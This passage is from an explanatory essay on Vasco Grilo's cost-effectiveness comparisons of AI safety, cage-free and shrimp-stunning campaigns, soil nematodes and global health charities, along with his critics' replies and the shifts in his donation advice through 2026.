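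Grilo replied by splitting survival into many possible futures. Suppose there are 101 futures, numbered 0 to 100, and future i is worth 10^i − 1, so future 0 (extinction in 2025) is worth nothing and future 1 is worth 9. If all the probability taken from future 0 goes to future 1, even removing the extinction risk entirely adds at most 9 to the expected value.

The arithmetic is right, but Crisford pointed out that it requires later dangers to get worse by just enough to cancel an earlier improvement in safety, and saw no reason why they would. The chance of reaching the far future is the chance of surviving the first year, times the chance of surviving the second if we survive the first, and so on. If there are three dangerous periods and we have a 90% chance of surviving each, our overall chance is 72.9%. Making the first period completely safe raises it to 81%. To keep it at 72.9%, the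 chance of surviving each later period would have to fall to about 85%.

Grilo agreed that his view implied this. He said he didn't expect people to become worse at handling risks, but thought it far easier to move probability from extinction in 2025 to extinction in 2026 than to an astronomically good future. His argument could apply to a grant that only delays a dangerous AI system by a year. It is less convincing for work that removes a danger, since the people who survive would face the same later risks as before.

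Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, made a similar objection. He imagined a risk that has a 1% chance of ending the universe at once and otherwise does nothing. He argued that removing it must raise the expected value of the future, since adding it would lower that value by 1%. Grilo agreed, but replied that removing such a risk would be practically impossible. He thinks risks are harder to reduce when they are briefer and when more is at stake.

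Cotton-Barratt then asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to childbirth. Birth takes about a millionth of a life, yet medical care during it can add decades. Grilo said the numbers for humanity were much more extreme, because the next year directly involves only about 10^-43 of the future's expected value. Cotton-Barratt thought the link between high stakes and difficulty was at best a pattern in past cases, and that raising the stakes of a given situation doesn't by itself make it harder to fix.

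Grilo also asked for an example of an intervention with a measured effect on welfare lasting more than a few centuries, and took the absence of examples as a strong reason to doubt permanent effects. Cotton-Barratt replied that we are bad at measuring anything over such periods, and suggested saving a species from extinction as a possible example. Grilo answered that a species' survival does not necessarily mean a lasting gain in welfare. The lack of examples is weak evidence for his view, because no one could have measured an effect over several centuries for any charity that exists today.

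Fin Moorhouse, another commenter, was more sympathetic. He illustrated the usual picture with a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, who can regain a normal lifespan only by surviving a dangerous week at sea. Humanity may be in the same position. But he agreed that this picture can mislead, because the measures needed to prevent extinction might rule out the best futures, or make very bad futures more likely along with good ones. He also thought literal extinction was the wrong test for AI, since he considered other bad outcomes much more likely. Grilo answered that even if the future will be either ruined or close to ideal, reducing extinction risk would increase the chance of the ideal one only infinitesimally.

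Grilo's reply to Dan Keys is in tension with his own estimate of the future's expected value. Keys asked readers to imagine many civilisations like ours. Some reach an astronomically good future after a near miss, so some of those that died out would have reached one too. Grilo replied that such civilisations are vanishingly rare. Yet in the distribution behind his estimate of 1.40 × 10^52, futures with more than 10^52 lives have a probability of about 6%. If they are vanishingly rare, the expected value of the future is much lower than he says.

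Grilo could defend his conclusion more easily by assigning the future a lower value. Crisford and Cotton-Barratt both found it plausible that humanity never had much chance of a vast future. Crisford added that a vast expected future requires most centuries to be extremely safe, which leaves little risk to reduce unless the present is unusually dangerous. Grilo did not take this approach. In September 2024 he still held that the future is astronomically valuable and that no intervention is astronomically cost-effective. His critics have the stronger argument on logical grounds.

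### Counting only people now alive

How would AI safety compare if we left future generations out? Grilo doesn't make the following calculation, but nearly all its inputs are his.

With 8 billion people alive, eliminating a 10^-6 risk of extinction over ten years would save 8,000 lives in expectation. At 51 DALYs per life, which is generous for adults because the figure is for young children, that is 408,000 DALYs. He estimated in November 2024 that cage-free campaigns averted 4.59 DALYs per dollar, so they could do as much good with about $89,000, less than the price of two of the Shrimp Welfare Project's stunners.

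At a risk of 10%, the same calculation gives 800 million lives, about 41 billion DALYs, and $8.9 billion of cage-free spending. The answers differ by five orders of magnitude only because the risk estimates differ.

A high risk doesn't by itself put AI safety ahead, because the ranking also depends on how much it costs to reduce that risk. To match cage-free campaigns on these figures, AI safety work would have to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point for every $890 million spent. The median threshold that Grilo collected is about a fiftieth of that rate. It corresponds to 0.089 DALYs per dollar, around nine times his benchmark for GiveWell's top charities. If welfare ranges were proportional to neuron counts, though, cage-free campaigns would fall to 3.6 times the benchmark, and AI safety would come out ahead even without counting benefits to future people.

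Grilo wrote that he would rather judge AI safety work by standard cost-effectiveness analysis, but neither of his June 2024 posts contains his own estimate of how much good a dollar spent on it does. He therefore bases his ranking on a comparison between a detailed calculation for hens and a general argument about probability.

### Whether AI safety helps animals

Someone who cares mostly about animals might still put AI safety first. Most of the animals who will ever live may be born in the future, and whoever controls advanced AI could decide how they live. Many people have begun to care about farmed animals, but an AI system that ignores human values may have no reason to.

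Michael Dickens, who publishes detailed explanations of his donations, ranks existential risk above animal welfare and considers misaligned AI the largest such risk. He thinks helping animals now probably has good effects on the distant future, but that these effects matter only under certain conditions, so he expects them to be worth less than reducing the chance of catastrophe. He admits that this judgment relies on a lot of speculation about the distant future.

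The opposite case starts from Grilo's earlier estimate that the suffering of farmed animals is 4.64 times as great as the happiness of all humans. If so, keeping the present world going adds more suffering than happiness, at least until farming changes. Moorhouse's point about very bad futures applies here too, since a civilisation that spreads beyond Earth could take animal farming with it. An AI system that does what people want might make meat cheaper. AI safety work looks best for animals if people come to treat them better, or if the work leads AI systems to give weight to animals' interests.

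### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause models

Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of each cause, which Grilo's posts don't do. In 2023 it introduced the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The tool repeatedly draws uncertain inputs at random so that users can see how their assumptions affect the spread of results. Grilo liked its assumption that existential risk projects make no difference after the year 3023.

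The organisation also published a separate comparison that year, which counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. It invented twelve existential risk projects costing $100 million each, with different chances of success and of backfiring, and classed three of them as implausibly effective. These are the average results for the other nine and for the main alternatives:

| Use of the money | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
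|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns, with welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities' own | 1,132 |
| Nine existential risk projects | 13 to 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, with hens' welfare range at 0.01 to 0.04 | 73 |
| Shrimp stunning, with welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities' own | 38 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 19 |
| Shrimp stunning, with shrimps' welfare range at 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.5 |

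These numbers support Grilo's ranking of hens above existential risk work, but the margin is modest and disappears for most of the nine projects if hens matter much less than assumed. They don't support his ranking of shrimp stunning. His figure of 639 DALYs per dollar for shrimp stunning is about 17,000 times the higher figure in the table, mostly because of the weight he gives to excruciating pain.

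Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026, using a newer model to divide donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The model combined 14 worldviews, which differ on the importance of animals, the far future and avoiding harm. Chris Leong, a commenter, put the share for animal welfare at 46% and thought this was too much given AI progress. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the model already cut the value of work outside AI safety by 40%, because AI might make such work pointless. He chose 40% after informally asking several people, including some at AI labs. He said that raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety.

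For catastrophic risks, the model assumed a "time of perils", in which danger is high now and drops to a lower level if humanity survives. Even a temporary cut in risk then improves the chance of reaching every later year. This assumption is nearly the opposite of Grilo's view, yet animal welfare still received almost half the money, partly because five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, counted nothing more than a century away. Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, called its reliance on a time of perils a weakness, since risk might stay flat or rise again.

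Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that lets users reduce the value of effects in each of six periods, the last starting after 500 years. Someone who agrees with Grilo could set the value of effects in the later periods close to zero. Rethink Priorities warns that nobody knows how to divide extinction risk between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and that small changes in those shares can move significant parts of the budget.

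The fund has since paid out more than $700,000. In its *Cross-Cause Fund* announcement of that first round, Rethink Priorities gave a figure of about 10 hens helped per dollar by The Humane League, based partly on average results from past spending. Grilo questioned this figure in the comments. Duffy agreed that the effect of the next dollar was what mattered and said she had found no good estimate of it.

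By then, Grilo's own view of the animal side of the comparison had changed. In May 2026 he told Rethink Priorities that reasonable guesses about how much animals matter ranged from hardly at all in practice to somewhat less than humans, and that reducing this uncertainty should come before acting on any one guess. In June he wrote that his best guess for shrimps' welfare range was much smaller than 0.1% of the human one, compared with the 3.1% he had used in 2024. At 0.1%, his estimate for stunning would fall from 639 to about 21 DALYs per dollar. It would fall to about 0.02 if welfare ranges were proportional to neuron counts, an option he asked the fund to offer. That is less than a dollar of AI safety work achieves for people now alive at the median threshold he collected.

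## What he has advised donors and grantmakers, and how soil animals changed it

Grilo announced a bet with Greg Colbourn on 4 June 2024, in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Most of his donations until then had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, but he now planned to give to The Humane League and wanted any winnings to go there too. He expected the bet to add about $8,700 to his donations, enough to improve 71,500 chicken-years. He considered this as good as saving 2,570 lives, based on the 15 DALYs per dollar he then assumed for chicken campaigns.

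By October 2024 he had estimated that stunning shrimp did far more good per dollar than chicken campaigns. In *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative*, he wrote that his next annual donations would probably go to the Shrimp Welfare Project.

### The appeal to grantmakers

In *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* (2023), Grilo had already asked institutions to make a similar move. He encouraged GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities, Founders Pledge (which advises entrepreneurs on giving) and Charity Entrepreneurship (which starts new charities) to shift some support from global health to animal welfare, and to include effects on animals when they evaluate global health charities.

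He argued for the shift by estimating that broiler campaigns were 1,790 times as cost-effective as the cheapest of GiveWell's top charities. He also cited the organisations' own numbers. Founders Pledge analysts had found The Humane League 852 times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. Open Philanthropy had written that if a year of a chicken's life is valued as much as a year of a person's, corporate campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top charities. It nevertheless practised what it calls worldview diversification, dividing its money among several moral outlooks instead of ranking everything on one scale. Grilo agreed with diversifying in general, but thought the grants could work against each other, since people whose lives are saved go on to eat farmed animals. He compared this to a fossil fuel company that cuts its own emissions while extracting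 more fuel.

To support his second request, he estimated that extra poultry farming cancels about 2.7% of the benefit of saving a life in the countries where GiveWell's top charities work, and 8% in South Sudan. He then calculated that, because more people means more cleared forest, saving lives affects insects and other wild arthropods on average about 1,150 times as much as it benefits the people saved. He couldn't tell whether the effect was good or bad for the arthropods. In 2023 he treated this as a reason for more research and went on recommending chicken campaigns.

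This appeal concerned global health money. Grilo didn't ask the five organisations to redirect any AI safety funding, though he moved his own donations away from AI safety in 2024.

Meanwhile, the Shrimp Welfare Project had lost a major funder when Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, dropped several cause areas. The charity's Aaron Boddy confirmed this in the comments on Grilo's shrimp post. The Navigation Fund planned to replace the lost funding until at least the end of 2026, but Boddy wanted more donors so that the charity would not depend on one funder again.

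### From farmland to nematodes

Until spring 2025, Grilo didn't consider wild animals when choosing between charities, because he didn't know whether their lives were good or bad. He changed his mind in June. In *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (Grilo, 2025), he argued that an effect can be enormous even if nobody knows whether it is good or bad, and that most charities affect soil animals far more than the people or animals they aim to help.

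Broiler campaigns push farmers to raise slower-growing chickens, which eat more feed per kilogram of meat and so require about 31 extra square metres of cropland for every broiler-year. A dollar spent on a campaign improves three broiler-years, adding about 94 square metres of cropland for a year. If that cropland replaces tropical savanna, the number of animals in each square metre of soil falls from about 3 million to 1.3 million. Nearly all of them are nematodes, which are tiny worms.

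Grilo's best guess was that these animals suffer more than they enjoy, so he counted the fall as a gain, worth 8.15 DALYs per square metre per year:

93.9 × 8.15 ≈ 765 DALYs averted per dollar

The chickens themselves gain 1.67 DALYs per dollar, and the effect on soil animals is 458 times as large. For cage-free campaigns, which need less extra land, the effect on soil animals is 29 times as large as the effect on chickens.

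Saving human lives also changes farmland. Grilo assumed that each added year of human life requires 8,700 square metres of agricultural land, the amount per person in low-income countries. GiveWell's top charities add 0.0157 years of life per dollar, which would require 137 square metres of farmland for a year. On these inputs, the charities help soil animals 90,300 times as much as they help people.

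The ratios are so large because there are about 4.9 × 10^20 soil nematodes, or 60 billion for every human. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated the number in topsoil from environmental data, and Grilo added about a tenth for deeper soil. How much a nematode's life matters is much harder to estimate. Grilo extrapolated Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges to an animal with 240 neurons and got about seven millionths of the human range. He then used Gemini, Google's AI model, to estimate how good soil animals' lives are compared with the life of a fully healthy member of the same species. The estimates were −67% for nematodes, −44% for mites and −38% for springtails, which are tiny wingless relatives of insects.

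Grilo put a very wide range around each answer, from 500 percentage points below it to 500 above. With that range, the probability that the animals have negative lives is 58.7% for nematodes, 55.8% for mites and 55.0% for springtails. These probabilities are only slightly above 50%, but expected value depends on the average, and multiplying the nematode average of −67% by trillions of animals gives a very large total. That average is small compared with the uncertainty around it. Raising it by less than a quarter of a standard deviation would make nematode lives good on balance and the extra farmland harmful.

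Grilo came to favour the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, run by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which has studied policies such as taxes on sugary drinks. He estimated that the fund extends human lives 12 times as cost-effectively as GiveWell's top charities, and therefore adds 12 times as much farmland per dollar. Counting soil animals, he put its cost-effectiveness at 13,400 DALYs per dollar, about 21 times his estimate for shrimp stunning. He also estimated that buying beef and throwing it away was more cost-effective than cage-free campaigns, and that Veganuary, which encourages people to try a vegan diet in January, was harmful. He dropped his view that organisations promoting effective giving should feature animal welfare more prominently. He acknowledged that the invertebrate charities he had previously recommended were much less likely to do harm than the fund.

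In *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, published in August, Grilo (2025) replaced Gemini's answers with a single guess of −25% for all soil animals and tested different neuron exponents. He still recommended the fund but no longer recommended charities for farmed invertebrates. The table gives his estimates of the effect on soil animals as a multiple of the effect on the intended beneficiaries.

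| | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 77,800 | 1,150 | 1.48 |
| Broiler campaigns | 1.22 million | 18,000 | 23.3 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 263 million | 610,000 | 41.5 |
| High Impact Philanthropy Fund | 206 million | 477,000 | 32.5 |

An exponent of 0.19 roughly reproduces Rethink Priorities' later welfare ranges, and Grilo preferred 0.5 at the time. For cage-free campaigns, the effect on hens is a negligible share of the total effect with an exponent of 0.5 and about two fifths with an exponent of 1.

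### What critics answered

Toby Crisford put Grilo's question about soil animals to ChatGPT, which gave positive values for all three groups. He pointed out that this would reverse every conclusion, and thought that a method that swings between "destroy all nature" and "destroy all humans" with each new piece of information must be the wrong way to make such decisions. Grilo agreed about the reversal, but he had little trust in anyone's estimate of these lives, including Gemini's. He said any negative guess not very close to zero would lead to similar advice. He added that nobody can destroy all nature, and that the choice is only whether to have slightly more or slightly fewer wild animals.

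Michael St. Jules, who had given feedback on the draft, objected to the precision of figures like 58.7%. With so little evidence, he would use a range, perhaps 40% to 70%. Reducing the number of soil animals might then remove mostly bad lives or mostly good ones, and a cautious donor could avoid interventions that change their numbers, or hedge. Grilo asked why 58.7% should be too low to act on if 70% would be enough. St. Jules replied that he had no such threshold in mind, and that the problem arises when the range includes values both above and below 50%.

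Another commenter asked whether this was "a Pascal's mugging by nematodes", meaning an argument that uses a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to justify almost anything. Grilo answered that the chance isn't so tiny. Rethink Priorities had put the probability that nematodes feel anything at 6.8%, compared with 8.2% for silkworms, so those figures alone give little reason to take insects seriously but dismiss nematodes.

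The first step of the argument is also shaky. Better conditions make chicken and eggs more expensive, so people buy less of them. When Grilo later accounted for this, he estimated that the reforms would reduce cropland, not increase it as he had first thought. The reduction would be about a tenth as large as the original increase for broiler reforms, and about four fifths as large for cage-free reforms. People who buy fewer eggs also eat more of something else, which could increase cropland again.

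Two of the inputs could each reverse the sign, so the ratios in the thousands don't support a recommendation to fund more farmland. They do support Grilo's narrower point that leaving soil animals out amounts to assuming their welfare is almost exactly zero. Joel Tan, who runs the fund that stood to benefit, called the argument "convenient" for his own work, wasn't sure how much to change his mind, and wanted more research.

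St. Jules also asked what would happen if AI transformed the world within five or ten years. Health policies take years to pass and longer to save lives, while a stunner can be running within eight months of an agreement with a producer. Grilo said that if he ignored everything after five or ten years, he would move strongly towards the Shrimp Welfare Project. He still counted later effects because he expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work.

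### From land use to research

By October 2025, Grilo ranked research on whether nematodes have good or bad lives above the High Impact Philanthropy Fund (Grilo, 2025, *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*). In November, he advised against simply funding whatever seemed to change land use most cheaply (Grilo, 2025, *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*). A commenter, Shloka, added as a further reason for caution that intensive farming may favour nematodes that breed fast and die in large numbers, which probably have worse lives than slower-breeding kinds. Farmland could then hold fewer nematodes, but each could suffer more.

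Shrimp stunning was one of the few interventions that still looked fairly safe, since it changes only how the animals die. But it might make shrimp slightly more expensive and lead some buyers to switch to farmed fish, which need a different amount of farmland for feed. At an exponent of 0.5, Grilo estimated that stunning a kilogram of shrimp is worth 0.136 DALYs, and that replacing a kilogram of farmed shrimp with farmed fish changes the welfare of soil animals by 364 DALYs. If buyers replaced more than about one kilogram in 2,700, the effect on soil animals would be larger than the benefit of stunning. He concluded that he didn't know whether stunning raises or lowers total welfare.

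Jim Buhler, a researcher, replied that shrimp might matter astronomically more than soil animals, in which case the number of soil animals wouldn't outweigh them. In January 2026 Grilo agreed that he had underestimated how uncertain this comparison is, and he made reducing that uncertainty his main recommendation. He had also become more pessimistic about studying soil animals alone, because even a change that clearly improved their lives could have larger unknown effects on soil microorganisms.

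Many people give nematodes no weight at all, so Grilo also made the argument with only ants and termites. His August 2025 results imply that moving one hen out of a cage for a year leads to roughly 700 fewer ant-years and 1,300 more termite-years in the soil. (He doesn't publish these two figures, which come from working backwards through his inputs.) Whether 2,000 insect-years matter more than one hen-year depends on how a chicken compares with an ant:

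- Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on welfare ranges, gives chickens a tentative range 5.48 times that of black soldier flies, and Grilo expects ants and termites to be close to the flies. The 2,000 insect-years then carry as much weight as about 360 chicken-years.
- A chicken has about 2,460 times as many neurons as a desert ant. At an exponent of 1, the insect-years carry as much weight as 0.8 chicken-years.
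- Grilo considers exponents from 0 to 2 reasonable, which makes a chicken's welfare range anywhere from 1 to 6.05 million times an ant's. At the top of that range, the insect-years carry as much weight as three hours of one chicken's life.

It is also unclear whether the overall effect is good or bad, since ants become rarer and termites more common. Grilo found that cage-free campaigns harm these insects about 20 times as much as they help hens, assuming an exponent of 0.19 and that both ants and termites have bad lives.

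In spring 2026 he gave 1 as his preferred exponent, up from 0.5. Even if one ignores soil animals, cage-free campaigns lose nearly all of their advantage over GiveWell's top charities at that exponent. He no longer claimed to know whether helping invertebrates does more good per dollar than helping people.

Grilo's position was much the same in mid-October 2026. When his old estimate that broiler campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities came up in a discussion, he said it had left out soil invertebrates, and that he had little idea whether chicken welfare reforms help or harm overall. He favoured work to reduce uncertainty about these effects and about comparisons between species. If he had to rely on Fischer's figures and couldn't fund research, he would try to increase or decrease the amount of farmland through the Good Food Institute or Giving What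 We Can. The Good Food Institute promotes alternatives to meat, which would presumably reduce farmland, and Giving What We Can raises money for charities that save lives, which would presumably increase it.

His own donations had moved in the same direction. In June 2025 he offered $3,000 towards research on soil animals, and that year he gave a few thousand dollars to the Arthropoda Foundation, which funds studies of insect and crustacean welfare.

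He still advises grantmakers, though on smaller points. In October 2026 he asked Rethink Priorities to correct the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund. The model assumed that the next dollar to GiveWell would be as cost-effective as its 2025 grants were on average, which was 16 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell was by then funding programmes at 6 times the benchmark, so Grilo thought the model overstated the cost-effectiveness of global health by a factor of 2.67.

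### Where the new money is going

Donors who made fortunes from AI are now funding many of the reforms Grilo used to recommend. Lewis Bollard, who leads farm animal grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, reported in *The AI Windfall* (August 2026) that new AI millionaires had given tens of millions of dollars to help farmed animals that year. He hoped the money could end cages across Europe and the Americas, replace fast-growing chickens, and stop the slaughter of farmed fish and shrimp without stunning.

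More donations may come from Anthropic employees. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the company had gone public at a value of $1.5 trillion, but that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Global health also stands to gain, because Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, three years after Grilo had asked it to shift funding towards animals.

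The research he now favours gets far less money. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds studies of wild animals' welfare, had granted $460,000 to invertebrate projects by November 2025, and Grilo found none of them were on ants, termites, springtails, mites or nematodes. The Shrimp Welfare Project received $2.9 million in 2024 alone. Wild Animal Initiative's director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

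Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026), whose signatories include PETA, urges the new donors to stop funding cage-free campaigns and fund plant-based food campaigns instead. One reason is that cage-free farms need more land and hens to produce the same number of eggs. In June 2025 Grilo counted that extra land as the main benefit of cage-free campaigns, but he now doesn't know whether it is a benefit.
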